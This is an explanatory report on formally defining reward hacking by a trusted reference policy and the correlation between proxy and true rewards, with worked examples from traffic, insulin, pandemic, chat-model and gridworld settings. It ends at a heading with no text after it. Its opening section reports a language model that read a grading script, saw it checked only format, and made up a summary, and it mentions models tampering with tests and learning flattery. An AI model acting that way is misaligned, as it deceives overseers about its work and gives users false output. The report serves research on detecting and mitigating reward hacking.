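# Defining reward hacking by a reference policy and the correlation between proxy and true reward

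## Proxy rewards, reference policies and the states a policy visits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to raise that score. For most interesting tasks, nobody can write down exactly how good an outcome is, so the agent trains on a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing unit tests for working code.

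Reward hacking happens when an agent increases its proxy reward through behavior its designers did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent spun in circles to collect powerups and ignored the race track. People readily agree about cases like this, but it is harder to define reward hacking precisely enough to prove anything about it. Laidlaw (2025) argued in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that the lack of such a definition has held back the search for remedies. With Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, he proposed judging both the proxy reward and the trained agent against a reference policy, a way of behaving that people already trust.

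Many writers now also say "reward hacking" whenever a language model cheats on a task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some authors reserve the term for exploiting a reward during training, while others apply it to exploiting any evaluation, even after training. In one of their runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarize was missing, read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two phenomena can occur separately. A model can learn to flatter because its training reward favors flattery, even when there is no test to cheat on, and it can cheat on tests without having learned to from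 a faulty reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition covers the exploitation of a training reward, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

### States, actions and two rewards

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. In a traffic simulator, the state might record each car's position and speed, and the action might set the speed of the cars the agent controls. When a language model answers a single question, the question is the state and the whole response is the action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action.

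A policy collects many rewards over time, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, combines them into one figure by giving later rewards less weight. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the normalized return:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of [R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of the rewards per step and is on the same scale as those rewards. With γ = 0.99, the first step has weight 0.01, the next has 0.0099, and the first hundred steps together have about 63% of the total weight.

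The true reward R expresses what the designers want. The agent has no access to R during training and instead trains on a proxy reward R̃. Designers may write the proxy by hand or learn it from human judgments, as developers of chat assistants do when they train a reward model on people's preferences between responses. In experiments, researchers need a true reward to score the result, so they choose a function to serve as R and hide it from the agent.

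### What a reference policy is in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues studied five simulated settings, which give a fair idea of the range.

| Setting | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging from an on-ramp onto a highway | Short commute times | Average speed of all cars | A copy of a standard model of human driving |
| Insulin doses for type 1 diabetes | A standard measure of the patient's health risk | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | A copy of an existing insulin controller |
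| Lockdown rules in a pandemic | Includes the political cost of decisions | Leaves the political cost out | A copy of hand-written strategies and of ones that governments used |
| A chat model answering prompts | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | The language model before reinforcement learning |
| A robot watering tomatoes on a small grid | Number of watered plants | Adds reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered | A policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

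For traffic, insulin and the pandemic, the researchers made a reference policy by training a neural network to imitate the behavior of an existing model, controller or set of strategies. For the chat model, the reference was an earlier version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses.

Laidlaw explains why a proxy should be judged against a reference policy by looking at how proxies are made. A designer who writes a reward by hand chooses a measure that works for the typical behavior they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of good traffic when people drive as they usually do. A designer who learns a reward from data collects that data by running some policy, and the learned reward can be expected to be accurate only on the kind of behavior in the data. In both cases, the reference policy represents the behavior on which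 the proxy is expected to be accurate.

A reference policy need not perform well. In the pandemic simulator, the reference policy's true reward was −12.26, while an agent trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. Trust means only that the designers know roughly how the policy behaves and could accept it if training failed. Laidlaw and colleagues call such a policy a "base policy", and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call it a "reference policy".

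### The share of time in each state

Marking out a policy's territory takes a precise account of where the policy goes. The occupancy measure supplies one. For a policy π it assigns to each pair of state and action the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

Here P is the probability, under the policy, of being in that state and taking that action at the given step. The shares are never negative and add up to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. Skalse and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − γ) and use discounted visit counts, which add up to 100 instead of 1 when γ = 0.99.

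Take an agent that starts in state A. At every step its policy moves it to state B with probability 0.01, and once in B it stays there for good. The chance that it is still in A after t steps is 0.99 to the power t, and the discount contributes another 0.99 to the power t. The share of time in A is then

0.01 × (1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9801) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.5025,

which leaves about 0.4975 for B. The even split may look odd for an agent that spends eternity in B and on average only a hundred steps in A. Discounting explains it. A discount of 0.99 has the same effect as a run that stops with probability 0.01 at each step, and the occupancy measure gives the chance of finding the agent in each state at the moment the run stops. In A the agent faces two events of almost equal probability, leaving and stopping, so it is close to a coin toss which comes first.

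Now let every step in A earn a reward of 3 and every step in B a reward of 1. The return is 0.5025 × 3 + 0.4975 × 1 ≈ 2.005. The general rule has the same form:

J(π, R) = the sum over all pairs (s, a) of μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

The proof only reorders a sum. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)γᵗ and summing over time gives each pair's reward a total weight of μ(s, a). So the return of a policy is the average reward under its occupancy measure.

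Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function, including an unspecified true reward. If training on a proxy lowers the true reward, the trained policy must have a different occupancy measure from the reference policy. This difference may be hard to see in the policy's actions, because a small change in the probability of an action can lead an agent to quite different states over a long run. Penalties on action probabilities alone can therefore fail to prevent large changes in the states the policy visits.

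### Two measures of departure

Let μ and μ_ref be the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy. The density ratio μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) is how many times as often the trained policy visits the state-action pair (s, a) as the reference policy does. If the ratio is 1 at every pair, the trained policy does not depart from the reference policy.

The ratio also lets one compute the trained policy's return from the reference policy's visits, which Liu and colleagues call a change of measure. Suppose the reference policy splits its time evenly between A and B, as the agent above nearly does. The trained policy leaves A a little more slowly, with probability of about 0.0067 per step, so it spends 0.6 of its time in A and 0.4 in B. The density ratios are then 1.2 in A and 0.8 in B. Averaging ratio times reward over the reference policy's time gives 0.5 × 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.8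 × 1 = 2.2, the same as the direct sum 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1. This method fails for states the reference policy never visits, because the ratio's denominator is zero there and the reference policy's experience contains no information about the reward in those states.

Two standard divergences each summarize the ratios in a single number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus one. Both averages are weighted by how the trained policy spends its time. The example works out as follows, using natural logarithms.

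| State | Trained share | Reference share | Density ratio | Trained share × log of ratio | Trained share × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.109 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.089 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.020 | 1.04 |

The KL divergence is about 0.020 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.04 − 1 = 0.040. The chi-squared divergence also equals the squared difference between the two shares, divided by the reference share and summed over the states, which here is 0.01 / 0.5 + 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.040. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions agree, and both are infinite when the trained policy visits a state that the reference policy never visits.

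*On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) proves that the ratio of the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence tends to one half as two distributions get closer, which explains why one figure is half the other. For small departures, the choice between the two divergences therefore matters little beyond a factor of two.

The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence matters a great deal when the trained policy departs far from the reference policy in states the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose the trained policy spends 1% of its time in a state that the reference policy visits one step in a million, and visits all other states in the same proportions as the reference policy. The density ratio in that state is 10,000. The KL divergence weights the logarithm of this ratio, 9.2, by 0.01 and comes to about 0.08 across all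 states. The chi-squared divergence weights the ratio itself by 0.01 and comes to about 100. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the KL penalty grows linearly with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it.

A cap on the chi-squared divergence also caps the KL divergence, because KL is never larger than ln(1 + chi-squared), a bound that appears in *Two-Moment Inequalities for Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information* (2017). The converse fails, as the rare state shows, where the KL divergence was 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence was 100.

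### What a definition has to settle

An informal definition is that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues find two gaps in this definition, and the states A and B are enough to show both.

Suppose someone trains the agent on the negative of the true reward, so that the reward is −3 in A and −1 in B. The best policy for this reward leaves A at once. Its share in A is 0.01, from the first step, and its share in B is 0.99, so its true return is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2.0 for a policy that splits its time evenly. Optimization has lowered the true reward, but few people would call this reward hacking, because nobody had reason to think the reward was any good. A definition must therefore separate a reasonable proxy, one that somebody might sensibly have chosen, from a reward that is unrelated or opposed to the goal.

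The other gap concerns how far the true reward has to fall. A definition has to name a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. An agent that never leaves A earns 3, the most possible, while the trained policy with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 earns 2.2. If anything short of the best counted as reward hacking, this policy would qualify even though it does better than the even split, and so would practically every policy trained on a proxy. With language models, heavy optimization against a learned reward eventually produces nonsense, which everyone recognizes as a failure, but a model may also end up with mediocre responses that are not obviously bad, and the definition has to settle whether those count.

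The earlier definition of Skalse and colleagues uses no reference policy and leaves both matters open. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite order. Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the true reward ranks it below. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable. The definition suits their question of whether optimizing a proxy could ever make things worse. But it classes the negative of the true reward as hackable along with the attic proxy, and it treats a reversal between two excellent policies the same as a collapse in true reward.

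A reference policy can define both which proxies are reasonable and when optimizing them has gone wrong. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and optimization has gone wrong if the resulting policy's true return is lower than the reference policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and highlights the same two features, the restriction to reasonable targets and the explicit threshold.

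## When optimizing a proxy counts as reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the two conditions, one on the proxy and one on the trained policy, in Definitions 4.1 and 4.2. Their traffic simulator, in which the agent controls a few cars among many human drivers, illustrates both.

### Average speed and the blocked on-ramp

Under Definition 4.1, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy with respect to a reference policy π_ref if r is greater than zero and

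r = the expected value, under μ_ref, of [(R̃(s, a) − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ̃] × [(R(s, a) − J(π_ref, R)) / σ]

Here σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's visits. Since J(π_ref, R) is the reference policy's average true reward, each bracket gives the number of standard deviations by which a reward lies above or below its average. So r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each state-action pair weighted by the time the reference policy spends there. Adding a constant to either reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves r unchanged.

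In the traffic simulator, the true reward is essentially the negative of the mean commute time, and the proxy is average speed. As an invented example of how the two can correlate, suppose human-like driving produces four situations, each a quarter of the time.

| Situation | Average speed in mph (proxy) | Minus the mean commute in minutes (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 60 | −4 |
| Steady traffic | 40 | −4 |
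| Uneven merging | 40 | −6 |
| Congestion | 20 | −6 |

The speeds average 40 and the true rewards average −5. The speeds deviate from their average by 20, 0, 0 and −20, which gives a standard deviation of √200 ≈ 14.1. The true rewards deviate by 1, 1, −1 and −1, which gives a standard deviation of 1. The average product of the two deviations is (20 + 0 + 0 + 20) / 4 = 10, so r = 10 / (14.1 × 1) ≈ 0.71, which makes average speed a 0.71-correlated proxy.

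Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

The proxy itself is hackable if at least one policy that is optimal for it meets this condition.

When the researchers trained on average speed, a computer-controlled car stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. The highway cars no longer had to make room for merging traffic, so they drove fast and raised the average speed. The cars stuck on the ramp never arrived, and the mean commute time grew without limit. In the invented numbers, a blocked ramp gives an average speed of 70 and a true reward of −60. A policy that keeps the ramp blocked therefore raises the proxy from 40 to 70 and lowers the true return from −5 to −60. This is reward hacking because the true return is now below the reference policy's.

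The blocked ramp did not affect the correlation because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the two rewards can diverge arbitrarily at state-action pairs with low or zero occupancy. This is strictly true only for zero occupancy, because a large enough error in a rare state can outweigh good agreement everywhere else. If the reference policy spent 0.1% of its time with the ramp blocked and the rest as in the table, r would fall from 0.71 to 0.29. If that share rose above about 0.6%, r would be negative and average speed would no longer qualify as a proxy.

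### The check in five environments

To test whether the definitions cover cases that people already regard as reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues built a reference policy for each of five environments and plotted the proxy against the true reward for state-action pairs drawn from it. They then trained a policy on the proxy alone and made the same plot for the pairs it visits. The traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators come from a study of reward hacking by Pan and colleagues (2022). The traffic reference policy is based on the Intelligent Driver Model. In the pandemic simulator, the agent bases its COVID-19 lockdown rules on test results. The insulin simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration approved, and its designers tuned the controller that the reference policy imitates.

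The tomato-watering grid has a sprinkler at the end of one narrow hallway and a tomato plant at the end of another, so an agent that stands in the sprinkler gives up real watering. In the language model setting, the researchers score a 1.4-billion-parameter reference model's responses to prompts held out of training.

Liu and colleagues reuse all five environments and list the terms of each reward, which shows exactly where the proxy and true rewards differ. The last two columns of the table give the median true reward over five training runs in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues.

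| Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Reference policy | After training on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time; acceleration and the gap between cars have the same weights in both | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost, which has weight 10, the same as infections | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin | Expected cost to the patient replaces health risk; no term in common | −72,600 | −599,000 |
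| Language model | A much smaller reward model gives the score | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato grid | Adds a large bonus for standing in the sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In all five environments, the proxy and the true reward correlated under the reference policy, but the policy trained on the proxy earned less true reward than the reference policy. The trained policies had typically found state-action pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward that the reference policy was very unlikely to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of the correlation. The breakdown explains the fall in true reward, but Definition 4.2 does not require it. For example, an agent that stays in one blocked-ramp state forever receives constant rewards, so the correlation under its own policy is undefined. It is still reward hacking because it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

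The paper shows the correlations as scatter plots and does not state the coefficients in its text. Liu and colleagues set the correlation r to 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin and 0.4 for the other two environments. They chose each value by trying several from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case return, rather than by measuring the correlation. They note that nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown.

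The check has two further limits. First, the true reward in the language model setting is itself a learned reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization. Second, every environment in the check is a case of reward hacking. The researchers wanted to test remedies, so they tuned their training settings to make hacking occur when nothing restrained the agent. The check therefore shows that the definitions catch these known cases, but not how often they would label harmless optimization as reward hacking. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of the nine settings they studied, so the other four could serve as controls.

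### Why a learned reward usually qualifies

A designer who learns a reward from data cannot compute its correlation with an unknown true reward. Lemma A.8 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a reason to expect a positive one anyway. Suppose the learned reward has a small mean squared error on the reference policy's state-action pairs, at most ε times the variance of the true reward:

expected value, under μ_ref, of (R(s, a) − R̃(s, a))² ≤ ε σ²

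Then R̃ is an r-correlated proxy with r ≥ 1 − ε. The proof expands the left side, which equals

σ² + σ̃² − 2 × covariance + (difference between the two averages)²

The last term is never negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives 2 × covariance ≥ (1 − ε)σ² + σ̃², which is at least (1 − ε)(σ² + σ̃²). Since σ² + σ̃² ≥ 2σσ̃, the covariance is at least (1 − ε)σσ̃. Dividing by σσ̃ shows that the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

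Suppose a reward model fitted to the four traffic situations predicts true rewards of −4, −5, −5 and −6. The errors are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0.5. The true reward has variance 1, so ε is 0.5 and the lemma gives r ≥ 0.5. The actual correlation is about 0.71. The lemma's bound is lower because it is looser than it has to be. By a standard regression result, no straight-line prediction of R from R̃ can have a mean squared error below (1 − r²)σ². R̃ is itself such a prediction, so r is at least √(1 − ε) when ε is below 1. In this example that bound is √0.5, which equals the actual correlation.

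The converse of the lemma is false. Each of the four predictions is a speed from the table divided by 20, minus 7, so average speed has the same correlation as the predictions, 0.71. But its mean squared error is 2,206 when miles per hour are compared directly with minutes. Definition 4.1 is a weaker requirement than accurate prediction, so it suits hand-written proxies that measure something in different units from the true reward.

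The lemma applies only to the distribution the training data came from. If engineers train a reward model on responses from one language model and then use a different model as the reference policy, a small error on the first model's responses does not establish how well the proxy and true reward correlate on the second's.

### One training run under four criteria

Definition 4.2 sets the threshold for reward hacking at the reference policy's true return, but other thresholds are possible. Suppose training starts from a reference policy with a true return of 0, and the best possible true return is 3. As the proxy return climbs steadily, the true return rises to 1 and then falls to 0.2, where training stops.

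| Criterion for reward hacking | At the peak (true return 1) | At the end (true return 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| True return below the reference policy's | No | No |
| True return past its peak while the proxy still rises | No | Yes |
| True return below the best possible | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy and true reward rank some two policies in opposite order | Yes | Yes |

The criterion of Laidlaw and colleagues is the only one under which the whole run is free of reward hacking. They reason that if training leaves the true return below the reference policy's, the designer may as well use the reference policy, and if training improves on it, the designer has gained something. By that standard, 0.2 is a modest success. A designer who knew about the peak might disagree, because training for too long lost four fifths of the available gain.

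Many researchers use "reward hacking" to mean this rise and fall of the curve. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a sketch of this shape and cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept climbing. Laidlaw and colleagues call the overoptimization of learned rewards in language models reward hacking, but under their Definition 4.2 it counts only when the true return drops below the reference policy's. The peak criterion has a drawback because it depends on the history of the run. If another run climbed straight to 0.2 and ended with the same policy, that policy would count as hacked in the first run but not in the second. The criterion is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it cannot classify a finished policy.

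The criterion of the best possible return counts nearly everything as reward hacking, as the previous section noted. The fourth criterion, from Skalse and colleagues, classifies a pair of reward functions rather than a run, so it gives the same result at every point on the curve. The run still provides evidence that the pair is hackable, because the final policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the policy at the peak.

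Almost every imperfect proxy fails this test. Suppose both rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy, with scores rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Some other policy scores 0.5 on the true reward and 0.7 on the proxy. An agent that tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4, scores 0.6 on both. The coin-tosser therefore beats the other policy on the true reward but loses to it on the proxy. Whenever a policy's two scores differ, some mixture scores between them, so avoiding a reversal requires the scores to agree on every policy. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can depend on the past, and prove a similar result for policies that depend only on the current state. When every policy is available, two reward functions avoid a reversal only if they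 rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

They chose such a strict condition because training can stop anywhere and can improve in sudden jumps, and they wanted a guarantee that raising the proxy return would never lower the true return, whatever path training took. They also suggested that later work look for proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimization, which is close to what a correlation with a reference policy offers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues as the less strict of the two.

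To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose the cleaning robot from the previous section has a reference policy that cleans each of the three rooms independently with probability one half, so it cleans 1.5 rooms on average.

- The true reward values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts rooms. The correlation is 0.96, and the two rewards never reverse a ranking.
- The kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3. The correlation slips to 0.91, but now the pair is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, and the true reward ranks it below (2.5 against 3). Under Definition 4.2 the proxy is still safe, since the policy that maximizes it cleans all three rooms.
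- Every room is worth 1, and the proxy rewards only the attic. The correlation is 0.58. Every policy that cleans the attic is optimal for this proxy, including one that cleans all three rooms and one that stops after the attic. The lazy policy earns 1, less than the reference policy's 1.5, so the proxy is hackable under Definition 4.2 as well. Whether reward hacking occurs depends on which of the equally good policies training happens to find.

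### Errors at single state-action pairs

All four criteria compare whole policies. Another family of definitions looks at individual state-action pairs. Some work on robust reinforcement learning, for which Laidlaw and colleagues cite Derman and colleagues (2021), assumes that the proxy is never off by more than some constant c:

|R(s, a) − R̃(s, a)| ≤ c for every s and a

Under this assumption, a policy's proxy return and true return differ by at most c, because a return is an average of rewards. A policy that maximizes the proxy has at least the reference policy's proxy return, so its true return can fall short of the reference policy's by at most 2c, which allows for a gap of c between proxy and true return for each policy. But the assumption is hard to satisfy. In the traffic simulator, the commute time of a car on a blocked ramp grows without limit, so no useful c exists. Laidlaw and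 colleagues reject the assumption because in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is off by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead says that reward hacking occurs when R̃(s, a) is much greater than R(s, a) for some state-action pair. This condition correctly picks out the sprinkler in the tomato grid, but it has two problems that Definition 4.2 avoids. It can hold at a pair the agent never visits, so a harmless agent can count as hacking. It also depends on the units and zero point of the reward. Adding 1,000 to the proxy everywhere changes no policy's rank but makes the proxy exceed the true reward at every pair.

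Singha also measures the average size of the gap between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that the policy visits. The proposed algorithm shrinks the reward where several value estimates or human raters disagree, assuming that the proxy's error is larger where they disagree more. An agent needs information about individual states and actions to tell which rewards to distrust, and a single correlation coefficient does not provide it. However, the proxy can still be wrong where all the estimates and raters agree.

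The idea that a proxy is informative only about familiar situations predates these definitions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treated the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. They assumed that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behavior in the environment they had in mind, and inferred which true rewards could explain that choice. If the designer never thought about lava, many true values for lava fit the evidence equally well, so a cautious agent avoids it. The designer's imagined training environment plays the role that the reference policy plays in Definition 4.1, but the result is a range of possible true rewards rather than a threshold for calling a policy hacked.

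### What a poor or unvarying reference policy does

Whether optimizing a proxy counts as reward hacking under Definition 4.2 depends on the choice of reference policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that this policy is a free parameter and that doing worse than it need not be harmful, since it may be very good. Their paraphrase of the definition omits the requirement that the proxy correlate with the true reward, but this doesn't affect their objection.

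A weak enough reference policy can also keep almost any policy from counting as reward hacking. In the pandemic simulator, the reference policy, which imitates real governments, scored −12.26, and training on the true reward raised the score to −2.65. A policy that scores −12 counts as a success, though it achieves under 3% of that improvement. If the reference policy had been as bad as the one that proxy training produced, which scored −29.57, a policy could do more than twice as badly as the imitation of real governments and still not count as reward hacking.

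A bad reference policy can also disqualify the proxy. In the invented traffic example, if the reference drivers blocked the ramp more than 0.6% of the time, average speed would correlate negatively with the true reward. Average speed would then not be a proxy under Definition 4.1, so no policy trained on it could be reward hacking under Definition 4.2, even one that blocked the ramp forever. Someone could therefore avoid the label by choosing a reference policy that lowers the threshold or removes the positive correlation. In practice, the remedy is to use a trusted reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues ask, and readers of any claim about reward hacking should ask which reference policy it uses.

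Marklund and colleagues raise a further point: a single threshold provides no scale, so a policy slightly below the reference policy and one far below it both count as hacking. Their own definition uses two reference values. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a city whose every block some random process has placed. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

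V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

If the baseline value is 0 and the orthogonal value is −10, a policy with a return of −0.2 is 0.02-catastrophic, and one with −8 is 0.8-catastrophic. In the paper's worked grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

They rejected three alternatives for the two values. Comparing against the best possible return does not distinguish an imperfect agent from a harmful one. The worst possible return describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual worry is an agent that causes harm while pursuing another goal. The return of random actions varies too much between environments, because random actions have little effect in some and cause severe damage in others.

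The objection about scale is valid for Definition 4.2 as written, but a designer can easily report how far the return has fallen. Dividing the drop by σ, the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, makes it unitless, and the guarantee in the next section uses the same measure. In the invented traffic example, the blocked ramp lowers the return by 55σ.

That division fails when σ is zero, and so does the correlation. If either the true reward or the proxy never varies over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, Definition 4.1 has a zero in the denominator and r is undefined. In a realistic case, the true reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy never completes the task. The true reward is then 0 wherever that policy goes, so no proxy can qualify. Designers most want a proxy for tasks like this, since they hope training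 will teach the agent to do what the reference policy can't.

When a reference policy succeeds very rarely, r is well defined but hard to measure. If the policy completes the task at one step in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 steps will contain no success about nine times in ten, and the correlation in such a sample is undefined.

### Rewards that rank policies alike but do not correlate

Definition 4.1 has a less visible weakness, which a short calculation brings out. Potential-based shaping, a technique that Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999, changes a reward without changing which policies are better. It uses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

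γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. In the discounted sum, the term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the term −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only −Φ(s₀) survives, and no policy has any influence over the initial state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact. Engineers use it to give an agent earlier hints about which way to go.

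Shaping can also turn a perfect proxy into one that fails Definition 4.1. For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, with true rewards of 1 and −1, and the action chooses the next state. The reference policy chooses evenly, the agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount is 0.9. The potential is twice the reward, so Φ is 2 in A and −2 in B. When the agent stays in A, the shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.8. Under the reference policy, each row of the table occurs a quarter of the time.

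| Current state | Next state | True reward | Shaped proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0.8 |
| A | B | 1 | −2.8 |
| B | A | −1 | 2.8 |
| B | B | −1 | −0.8 |

The true reward and the shaped reward both average zero, and their average product is (0.8 − 2.8 − 2.8 + 0.8) / 4 = −1. The true reward has variance 1, and the shaped reward has variance (0.64 + 7.84 + 7.84 + 0.64) / 4 = 4.24. Their correlation is −1 / √4.24 ≈ −0.49, so the shaped reward is not an r-correlated proxy. But every policy has the same return under both rewards, because the potential of the starting state averages zero, so training on the shaped reward is as good as training on the true reward. For example, an agent that always chooses A has a return of 0.9 under either one.

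The reverse case is more troubling. Multiplying the whole proxy column by −1 gives a shaped version of the negative of the true reward, which ranks all policies in exactly the wrong order. Its correlation with the true reward is +0.49, so it counts as a reasonable proxy under Definition 4.1. An agent that maximizes it always chooses B and has a true return of −0.9, compared with 0 for the reference policy, so this is reward hacking under Definition 4.2. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the correlation to exclude the negative of the true reward, but it doesn't exclude this shaped version.

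This can also happen with a proxy that doesn't look contrived. If the potential equals the reward instead of twice the reward, the shaped proxy gives 0.9 for choosing A and −0.9 for choosing B, so it rewards the agent for going to the right place instead of for being there. This proxy also ranks every policy correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is zero under the reference policy that chooses A and B equally often.

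A version of this problem arises in single-response language model training. With a discount of zero, shaping adds an offset to the reward that depends only on the prompt, so it never changes which response to a prompt is better. Developers often train reward models on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and those comparisons cannot determine the offset. Suppose the true reward of a response is equally likely to be 1 or −1 on every prompt, and the reward model matches it except for an offset of +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half. The proxy's variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so the correlation r is 1 / √10 ≈ 0.32 instead of 1. Lemma A.8 does not help here, because a model can predict every comparison correctly and still have a large squared error.

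The criterion of Skalse and colleagues is unaffected by shaping because it depends only on how rewards rank policies, but it is strict, as described above. A graded measure that ignores shaping also predates Definition 4.1. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed a distance called EPIC, which puts both rewards into a standard form before correlating them. For each transition, the standard form subtracts the average reward of the current state, adds γ times the average reward of the next state, and subtracts a constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. If ρ is the correlation between the standard forms, the distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

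The shaped proxy averages −1 in state A and 1 in state B. In standard form, the transition from A to A has reward 0.8 − (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, and the transition from A to B has reward −2.8 + 1 + 0.9 = −0.9. Transitions from B also have reward 0.9 for going to A and −0.9 for going to B. The true reward has the same standard form. For example, its reward for going from A to A is 1 − 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The correlation is therefore 1 and the distance is 0. For the shaped negative of the true reward, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. EPIC corrects the raw correlation's error in both cases.

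Definition 4.1 could adopt the same step. The standard form is a shaped version of the original reward, apart from a constant, so using it would not change the difference between any two policies' true returns or the threshold in Definition 4.2. The drawback is that EPIC averages over next states drawn independently of the current state, so it needs reward values for transitions that may be impossible in the environment, such as a car jumping from the ramp to the far end of the highway. This is a problem because a learned reward is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data.

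## What the correlation guarantees about true reward

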